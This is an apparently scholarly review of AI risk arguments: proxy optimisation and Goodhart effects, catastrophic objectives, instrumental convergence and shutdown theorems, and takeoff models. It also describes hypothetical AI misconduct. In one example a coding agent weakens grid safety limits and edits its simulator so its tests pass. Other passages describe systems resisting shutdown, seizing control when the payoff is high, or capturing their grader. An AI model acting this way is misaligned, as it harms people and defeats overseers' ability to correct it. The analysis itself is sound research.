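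Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, used recent proofs by other mathematicians to distinguish milder and worse forms of Goodhart's law. They define the error as the proxy's score minus the true value. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, the highest-scoring options are good, and more optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. They consider harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many respects that a proxy ignores. They also argue that developers cannot find the point at which optimisation becomes harmful in advance, since that would require knowing the true values that the proxy replaced.

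However, the proofs cover only certain families of probability distributions, and without a way to measure the errors, nobody can show that the breaking point is near. Neth cites some experimental evidence that it exists. Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) trained language models against a learned model of people's preferences and found that quality rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

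### Goods at their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) generalise the four-goods story in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Physical limits stop all the attributes from rising together, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum.

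To prove this, suppose that some art remained in the final state. The robot could remove a little of it without lowering its score, then use the freed resources to make a little more food. That would raise its score, so the state could not have been final. The proof depends on the model's assumption that reducing any omitted attribute frees something the robot can use.

An attribute's minimum may be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions under which the robot does more harm than good. They require that extreme change in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, a condition that mathematicians express as *compactness*. The robot can then push welfare below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

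"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, welfare rose for a while, levelled off and then dropped below its starting point. The same thing happened when any other pair of attributes was rewarded.

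Neth objects that compactness is the wrong condition. In one of his examples, happiness x and beauty y must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither can fall below zero, and welfare is x + y. A machine that maximises happiness alone reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25. This lowers welfare from 6 to 4.25 if people start with three units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if they start with two, even though compactness holds in both cases. The condition also rules out any measure of welfare that has a worst possible value, yet an optimiser could surely do harm even if there were a limit to how bad things could get.

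He proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today and every possible world with that good at its minimum would be worse than today's. Together with the theorem about minimums, it implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. In the four-goods case, Actual Balance holds under the geometric mean at any budget. Under the sum of square roots, it holds at a budget of 100 but fails once the machine can raise the budget above about 133, because a world with the other three goods and no love could then score above today's 20.

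The central question is whether any amount of other good things would compensate for a world without love, and the answer depends on the reader's own values, not the mathematics. Someone who thinks nothing would compensate has a strong reason to accept claim 2 for a machine whose objective omits love and that can use the resources love depends on. Even then, the theorem covers only where the process ends, not how long it takes, and a machine might improve people's lives for a long time before making them worse.

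Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In one, a robot would keep every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, so that any gain in its objective would also be a gain in welfare. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, a person can revise the objective at regular intervals, choosing whichever attributes matter most at the time. If the machine has pushed food to 49 units and love to 1, another unit of food adds 0.07 to the sum of square roots and another of love adds 0.41, so the person would tell it to increase love. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such revisions can keep welfare rising if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in, and does not obstruct the revisions. If the machine may waste resources, the only choice with a guaranteed result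 is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state.

To make these revisions, the person has to know the level of every attribute and how much each one matters. Neth points out that people use proxies because they lack this knowledge. He suggests a more modest strategy, which he calls "chill optimization", in which people let the machine run until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. They need to judge only whether life is getting better or worse, but that can be hard when harm takes years to appear or has several possible causes.

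### One wrong value

An objective can also go wrong without omitting any good. It might weigh the goods badly, or count something that merely tends to accompany what people want. Neth criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for leaving out proxies that count every good but combine the goods too simply. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied machines whose values match people's almost everywhere.

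One example is a machine that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash. The machine's objective matches people's preferences for every outcome except the crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
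| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

To represent optimisation of different strengths, Cross and colleagues use a formula from physics, the Boltzmann distribution. The probability of outcome x becomes

P(x) = p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y) · e^(k·g(y))

where p(x) is the probability of x before the machine acts, g(x) is the machine's value for x, and k is its optimising power. The sum in the denominator runs over all outcomes y and makes the probabilities add up to one. When k is zero, nothing changes. As k grows, the outcome that the machine values most takes a larger and larger share of the probability. If all four outcomes are equally likely at the start, the results are as follows.

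| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Expected value to people | Expected value if the machine shared people's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

A weak machine that puts the wrong value on a crash does hardly any harm, and someone watching it might see nothing unusual, but a strong one causes a crash almost every time. The same increase in power would have been beneficial if the machine had valued the crash as people do.

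Cross and colleagues call a machine's values *catastrophic* if, as its power grows, the expected value to people sinks to the lowest level available, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation. They proved that if people consider no outcome perfect, a single error in the machine's values can make them catastrophic, so a developer can rule this out only if those values agree with people's on every outcome. This quickly becomes impractical, since a junction with just 20 switches has more than a million possible settings. If people consider some outcomes perfect, there is more room for error, because catastrophic values would have to underrate all of those outcomes as well as overrate the worst one.

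Their result for continuous worlds, in which outcomes vary gradually, is more pessimistic. Suppose developers can ensure that the machine's values rarely differ from people's by more than some small amount. However small that amount and however rare the exceptions, some catastrophic set of values still meets this condition. One example is people's own values with a very thin spike added at the worst outcome, tall enough that the machine prefers that outcome to any other. Sampling will almost never hit the spike if it is thin enough, but a sufficiently strong optimiser will find it.

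Cross and colleagues also proved that a machine can value every good people value and still serve them badly if it trades the goods off differently. Among the outcomes where no good can increase unless another decreases, the one people like least is the one that some machine ranks highest, even though that machine always counts more of any good as better. In their example, an AI restaurant manager that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may spend its whole budget on the cheapest ingredients, serving as many meals as possible and abandoning satisfaction completely.

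Suppose the machine in the four-goods example adds up the units of food, safety, love and art, but counts each unit of food as worth 1% more than a unit of anything else. A strong optimiser then puts all 100 units into food, and the sum of square roots falls to 10, which is worse than the 14.1 people got from the machine that ignored love and art. The small error in weighting determines which good gets all the units, but most of the damage comes from treating the goods as interchangeable.

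### Existence and likelihood

All these results about nearly correct values show that catastrophic objectives exist, but not that training is likely to find one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe their spike as unnatural and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to suit people well. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each objective. Trained networks tend to learn simple patterns, and human values with an added spike are less simple than human values alone. But how simple a pattern is depends on the language used to describe it, so a general preference for simplicity does not determine how likely each objective is.

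Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments applies here too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a similar point about good futures, which is that an outcome can be a tiny share of the possibilities and still be easy to reach if people aim for it well. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to make them.

However, rare errors matter more under strong optimisation than in ordinary tests. Nobody chooses handwritten digits to fool the network that reads them, but an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, and the highest score may well come from an error. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune demonstrated such errors in real networks by publishing images that people could not recognise but that image classifiers labelled with great confidence. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly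 by studying crashes, so the comparison with flight is most reassuring if people can survive early failures of advanced AI, contrary to claim 5.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They studied objectives that score only outcomes and ignore how the machine brought them about. These are attractive because a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Training a machine to imitate people's actions avoids such an objective, but makes it less likely to discover something people don't know how to do.

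Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One acts at random, so it falls over and lies on the floor, and the world stays roughly as it was. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random objective, so it rearranges the world into something that people would probably find worthless. They place a safety threshold between these two outcomes and call any outcome below it a catastrophe. On this definition, the danger comes from competence, since a random agent rarely causes a catastrophe.

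One practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to have few outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages happen when safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent relaxes the safety limits. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The operator could forbid either trick after noticing it, but could not list every possible trick in advance.

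The main theorem gives a minimum for the information I, in bits, that a safe objective must contain about people's true preferences:

I ≥ (1/a) × [ t · log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)) ]

Here t is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. The baseline b is the average value that a capable machine produces by maximising a random objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The *attainability* a is a capable machine's highest average chance of bringing about any one outcome, across the many environments it could face.

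With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

The formula is easier to understand if we imagine the designer listing safe outcomes for the machine to aim at. The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome among the many bad ones. But the machine usually can't reach any given outcome on the list. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the designer needs to list about a million before the machine is likely to be able to reach one.

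With these numbers, the requirement is only 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and they suggest that the list might need millions or billions of entries. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the quantities for a real system. The theorem shows what would make a safe objective require a lot of information to specify, but without good estimates of a and b, it can't show that specifying one is infeasible.

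It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A machine that learned that a blackout in Paris is bad would then have learned nothing about a blackout in Lyon. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. In this version, a is the chance of reaching a group. If the machine could reach some group half the time, the minimum in the worked case would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 5.

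They doubt that grouping helps so much, because if the machine can't bring about one outcome, it probably can't bring about similar ones either. This is plausible for narrow groups but less so for broad ones. A competent operator can keep the lights on most of the time, even though no operator can arrange one exact history of an electricity grid. But a group that broad includes histories in which the machine kept most lights on by cutting off hospitals, so the outcomes in it would differ greatly in value. How much information a safe objective needs depends on whether some groups are broad enough to reach and still narrow enough to exclude such cases.

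Pre-training on human text may provide both the information and the categories. A language model can apply what it has read about one blackout to another. The theorem still applies, since it covers objectives that a machine learns from data as well as those that a programmer writes by hand, but pre-training may meet its requirement. For that, the information has to be in the objective that the machine pursues. The o3 experiment showed that a model's knowledge of what its developers want is not enough.

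The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the machine learns about its surroundings, and that the machine then finds the best possible plan for it. Present systems may not meet these assumptions. Developers usually stop training early and release a model that no longer learns, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may not be explicitly maximising anything. They do not settle when it would still behave as if it were maximising something.

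### The right amount of optimisation

Even a very imperfect objective can be useful if the machine does not pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". They describe a machine that chooses its behaviour P to maximise

λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is its starting behaviour, D measures how far P has moved away from it, and λ is the optimisation pressure. They proved that for any amount of information, however small, there is an objective containing no more than that amount, and some level of pressure, with which the machine does better than it would by acting without information. The proof requires only that some behaviours that look equally good beforehand may turn out to differ in value.

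The solution to this problem has the same form as the railway formula, with λ in place of k, so the junction can serve as a test. If all four outcomes are equally likely at the start, no amount of optimisation helps, because the expected value to people falls as soon as optimisation begins. Suppose instead that the machine starts from the habits of a competent signaller, which lead to a crash 1% of the time and to each of the other three outcomes 33% of the time. Its values, including its mistake about the crash, are unchanged.

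| Optimising power k | Expected value to people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.001 |

Moderate optimisation now helps, since the machine mostly moves away from needless turns before it discovers the crash. The good starting habits only delay the crash. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some objective will work at some level of optimisation pressure, but not that the designer's existing objective has a safe level. It also gives the designer no way to detect when the best level has passed.

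In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a machine with a built-in limit of this kind, called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a range of actions, such as those a competent person might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If q is 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was at the start. A disaster that people would cause once in a million decisions can happen at most once in 10,000 decisions.

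This protection depends on how common bad actions are at the start. At the junction with the competent signaller, the machine ranks the crash first, and the crash makes up one-tenth of the top 10%. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% therefore crashes the trains 10% of the time, and the expected value to people is 0.81. If it chooses from the top 1%, it crashes them every time. Small risks also build up over many decisions, so a risk of one in 10,000, repeated independently 1,000 times, becomes a total risk of nearly 10%.

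Developers already use milder limits on language models, often penalising a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its pre-trained version or stopping the training early. Maier and colleagues want to deliberately limit the optimisation of general-purpose AI, either by stopping with a margin of safety or by restricting what the model can represent. Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2024) showed that penalising movement away from the starting model is not always enough. If extreme errors in the proxy are common enough, a model can stay close to its starting point and still earn enormous scores without becoming any more useful.

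All these limits reduce what the machine can do for people. Marklund and colleagues regard reducing the risk without losing capability as an open problem. They suggest that a machine could keep learning people's preferences as it works, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and using feedback on what it has done. It would then depend less on starting with a perfect objective, but people would have to recognise bad results in time to correct them.

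The loss could be largest in the work people most want superintelligence to do. Suppose human researchers would think of a particular cure for cancer once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of their ideas would propose it at most once in 10 million. Choosing from a smaller top fraction could make the cure more likely, but it would raise the upper limit on the probability of a disaster by the same factor.

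## Why a system with a narrow aim might seek resources and resist shutdown

Most remedies for a flawed objective, such as regular revisions, depend on people being able to change it or switch the machine off. Claim 3 is that a capable system with a narrow aim would resist such correction and gather resources, even if nobody had trained it to value either.

### Means that suit most ends

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom called the word misleading. People have no drive to file tax returns, but most file them because failing to would interfere with their other goals.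 In the same way, he argued in his thesis of *instrumental convergence*, some means help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Survival is the simplest case, because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if it is still running. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid being shut down even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

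Bostrom argued that resources are useful for a wide range of goals, because good enough technology can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. A machine that cared only about its home planet could still use material from elsewhere to build defences for it and computers to plan its future. One self-copying probe could start settling much of the universe, so acquiring more resources would take very little effort and even a slight benefit would justify it.

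A modest goal is not an obvious safeguard. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count and whether each one met the specification. Suppose it starts out 90% sure of success, and each round of checking and repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The rounds add 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09, and so on, always more than zero. But the machine would continue forever only if checking had no drawback under its goals. If each round counted against those goals as much as a 0.1-point drop in the chance of success, the machine would stop after two, because a third would add only 0.09 points.

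Bostrom also noted that an agent may not seek more resources if acquiring them takes too much effort or if it faces rivals as strong as itself. It may even change its own goals on purpose, for instance to become a partner whom others can trust. But he warned against relying on such reasons for safety. A machine calculating the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits, then destroy them as soon as it expected that doing so would produce more.

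### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built a complete argument for catastrophe around this idea. He argued that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build very capable AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
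4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. He put less weight than some other writers on a sudden leap in capability or on one system coming to dominate the world, and he tried not to rely on the idea that agents maximise a utility function. Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with most goals, misaligned agents have a reason to seek it, and designers will struggle to find useful goals that don't give an agent that reason.

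*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which works from a version of these premises, adds the precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Without that knowledge, a system could hardly hold back until a good moment to act.

### A theorem about shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized part of this reasoning. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward at each step that depends on its current state. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t times its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The agent always follows the best possible policy for its rewards.

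They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can collect after s. The fraction in front turns this total into a reward per step.

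Suppose a patient machine must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a hall with three rooms, and the machine can stay permanently in any one of them. The rewards for shutdown and for each room are four independent random draws between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four. If the hall had 999 rooms, shutdown would be best one time in a thousand.

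Turner and colleagues defined "most reward functions" without assuming that rewards are random in this way. For any given reward function, they considered every way of rearranging its rewards among the states and counted how many arrangements favor each option. For example, rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of them, and the hall is the better choice in the other 18.

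The proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with a room's makes that room the best outcome. Each assignment of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours the hall, and in this case three. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

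Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Trained systems rarely follow the best possible policy, most real tasks hide part of the situation from the agent, and designers choose rewards on purpose. Even within the model, the more powerful position is not always the better choice. In one small example, a route that leaves three end states open has a power of 3/4, and a more direct route to two of them has a power of 2/3. The direct route is still best two times in three, because the best end state is usually one of those two. The theorem also does not cover the further step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense, which they offer as a conjecture.

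### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it leads to Carlsmith's conclusion. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one. *Goal realisation* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that these agents would probably pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

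Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people try to take over the world, and he thinks most wouldn't want to even if they expected to succeed.

Something can also be useful without being worth the time or effort it takes to get, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). A billion dollars would probably help him, but he values the time it would take to become a billionaire more than the money, so he doesn't try. A robot whose only goal was to bring someone milk from the shop as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to hoard resources on the way.

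Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, adds that the thesis leaves open how much power an agent would want. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more is not always better for him. Svarc argues that the thesis implies catastrophe only if seeking power is the best way to achieve a wide range of plausible goals even when it destroys humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose two-premise argument he was criticising, were sympathetic and agreed that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other states.

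Thorstad also objects that the shutdown theorem helps to explain why people might fail to switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why a system would try. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want in order to save the whales.

This objection is stronger against Carlsmith's argument, which requires agents that seek power over people, than against claim 3. The worst case requires only a system that keeps pursuing a flawed objective while people try to correct it, because pursuing that objective is what causes the harm.

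### What counting goals can show

The theorem's conclusion also depends on how the modeller divides up the possible outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine does things such as count sheep, moving freely but never able to leave. If Dreamland has 97 end states and the hall still has three rooms, a random reward function puts the best outcome in Dreamland 97% of the time, so by the theorem's reasoning most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there.

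If this result is right, adding harmless states to Dreamland is an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless. Critics of the result will probably reply that a sophisticated machine would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds that plausible, but it also undermines the original theorem. If adding harmless states to Dreamland doesn't affect what an agent will do, neither does the model's representation of shutdown as a single state.

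An agent also acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1, robbing her −100, blackmailing her −150 and murdering her −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, 18 make some crime the best option, just as 18 of the 24 arrangements favoured the hall over shutdown. This doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing made those other values unlikely. Adding more crimes to the list would not make them more likely. Belrose and Pope objected on much the same grounds to counting the concepts that fit a set of examples.

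Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's goals are random, and asks what would follow. In a one-off choice between two options, a random agent is just as likely to prefer either one. He did find three biases in other cases:

- When there are several options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves little to chance. An uncertain option averages over good and bad outcomes, so it seldom comes out best.
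- The agent is more likely to choose options that lead to further choices. If it sees ten prizes, one a day, and must stop once it takes one, the first prize is the best only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.
- In many decisions, the agent is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, as Bostrom expected. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the general idea behind this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

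None of these is quite a bias towards survival or power. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but offers the same choice again if it lives. A bias towards further choices favours roulette. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, since other agents keep forcing new decisions on it. An outcome can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but rarely choose either.

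In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited thesis that does not depend on counting states. On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and something else besides. An agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If a position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival normally counts as more power in this sense, because a surviving agent can either act or do nothing, while a destroyed agent can only do nothing. The Dreamland example does not undermine this argument if the machine can count sheep just as well outside Dreamland.

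In real choices, gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict what random agents will choose. In a case with ten possible outcomes, which of two positions is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome it chooses and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome will prefer the first position, where it avoids that outcome for certain instead of with a 92% chance. An agent that wants only one of the ten will prefer the second, where it has a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%.

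Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts most about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many strong rivals, like the present one.

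### When taking control pays

Thorstad's bank robbery example relies on his having other values that hold him back. A system with one unbounded aim has no competing scruples. Suppose it scores C if it cooperates with people, T if it takes control successfully, and nothing if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of success, trying pays when

p × T > C

The answer then depends heavily on the objective.

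| Objective | Score for cooperating | Score for taking control | When trying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips without limit | 1 million | 1 trillion | If the chance of success is above one in a million |
| Paperclips, with gains that level off at 100 | 95 | 100 | If the chance of success is above 95% |
| Paperclips without limit, minus 2 trillion if people lose control | 1 million | −1 trillion | Never |

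If the gains from more resources level off, a weak system would leave people in charge, but a system that was almost sure to succeed in taking control would not. A very capable system may therefore be dangerous even without a strong preference for power. Bostrom's point about easily acquired resources leads to the same conclusion, since even a slight preference for more is enough to make a system acquire them when doing so takes almost no effort.

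Gallow replies that a cost is whatever an agent does not want, so the claim that costs fall as intelligence rises assumes something about the agent's desires. This objection is fair if the agent's goals are unknown, but it is much weaker for a system whose only goal is to make paperclips, because destroying anything else is not a cost to that system.

An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends so deferential that they will accept whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggests, so each has complete power over the order. But when a machine's goals conflict with those of the people around it and neither side will give way, more power for one tends to mean less for the other. He also thinks the exact probability that the first superintelligence would seek power matters little for policy, since even 50% would be more than enough to worry about.

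Defenders can also make the argument without appealing to random goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent whose goal takes time to achieve has a reason to persist, because an earlier shutdown would make it less successful. This holds whatever other goals the agent might have had, so it avoids the objections to counting goals. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

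Some objectives give a machine a reason to accept shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues studied a machine whose objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. Suppose its plan is, by its own estimate, equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her. Going ahead is worth 0 on average. Letting her decide is worth 5 on average, because she will allow the plan if it is good and switch the machine off if it is bad. A machine certain that it should make paperclips has nothing to learn from her decision, so it lacks this reason to let her decide.

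An agent might also dislike the act of seizing power itself, as most people dislike stealing. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's values, it is no more likely to dislike seizing power than to like it. But developers do know something about a system's values, since they can train it to leave people in control. How much this helps depends on whether the training carries over to situations where the system could easily take control, and developers can't safely test those in full.

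Instrumental convergence survives these objections only in a conditional form. A system has a strong reason to gather resources and resist shutdown if it steadily pursues a long-term aim, keeps gaining from more resources, gives little weight to people's control, and has a fair chance of success. Some of these conditions can be weaker if others are stronger. For example, a near-certain chance of success can make up for gains that level off. Power would help with most possible goals, but this does not show that any real system will meet these conditions.

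A narrow objective in claim 1 is therefore not enough to support claim 3. A coding model whose only aim is a high score on its present task has a reason to avoid shutdown until the grader has finished, but not afterwards. The same model would have a lasting reason to resist if its aim included all its future scores. It might also seek control of the grader, if that were the surest way to score well. The o3 experiment measured whom a model tries to satisfy, but not how far ahead it plans.

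## Whether AI capability could grow fast enough to escape correction

A system that would gain by resisting correction may still be too weak to resist it. Claim 4 is that AI capability will grow faster than people's ability to correct it. The usual argument for this claim is that AI will speed up its own development.

In a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

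The argument leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the one before. If doubling a machine's capability makes the next improvement four times as hard, progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

### When feedback speeds growth up

A simple model includes both effects. Let S be the level of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k × E^a / S^b

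where k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because ten researchers rarely achieve ten times as much as one. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

While people do the research, research effort (E) grows only as fast as companies hire. Software efficiency (S) can then grow at a steady rate, with the extra staff only making up for new ideas being harder to find. Once AI supplies the effort, E is roughly proportional to S, because doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a − b), so growth speeds up only if a is larger than b. In the three cases below, the first doubling takes 12 months.

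| | a − b = 0.2 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | the same | 15% longer |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Next ten doublings together | 1.4 years | 10 years | 81 years |

When a − b is 0.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would occur within 7.7 years. No real process can double infinitely many times, so at some point a must fall or b must rise, but the model doesn't predict when.

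A *takeoff* is a period in which AI capability takes less and less time to double because AI improves AI. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, even if each doubling takes only a week.

A single jump in effort can also look like a takeoff for a while. Suppose a and b are both 0.3 and a company suddenly gets ten times as much research effort. Its software's growth rate doubles at once, because 10^0.3 is about 2. But if effort stays at the new level, growth falls back to its old rate by the time the software has improved tenfold. A company whose progress has just doubled in speed might therefore be seeing either a takeoff or a temporary boost.

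### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tracks AI capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives AI models the same tasks and, for each model, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

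A time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, and a model usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person does. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time for AI time horizons at 196 days, or about seven months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons would grow tenfold in a year at the newer pace, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older one. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

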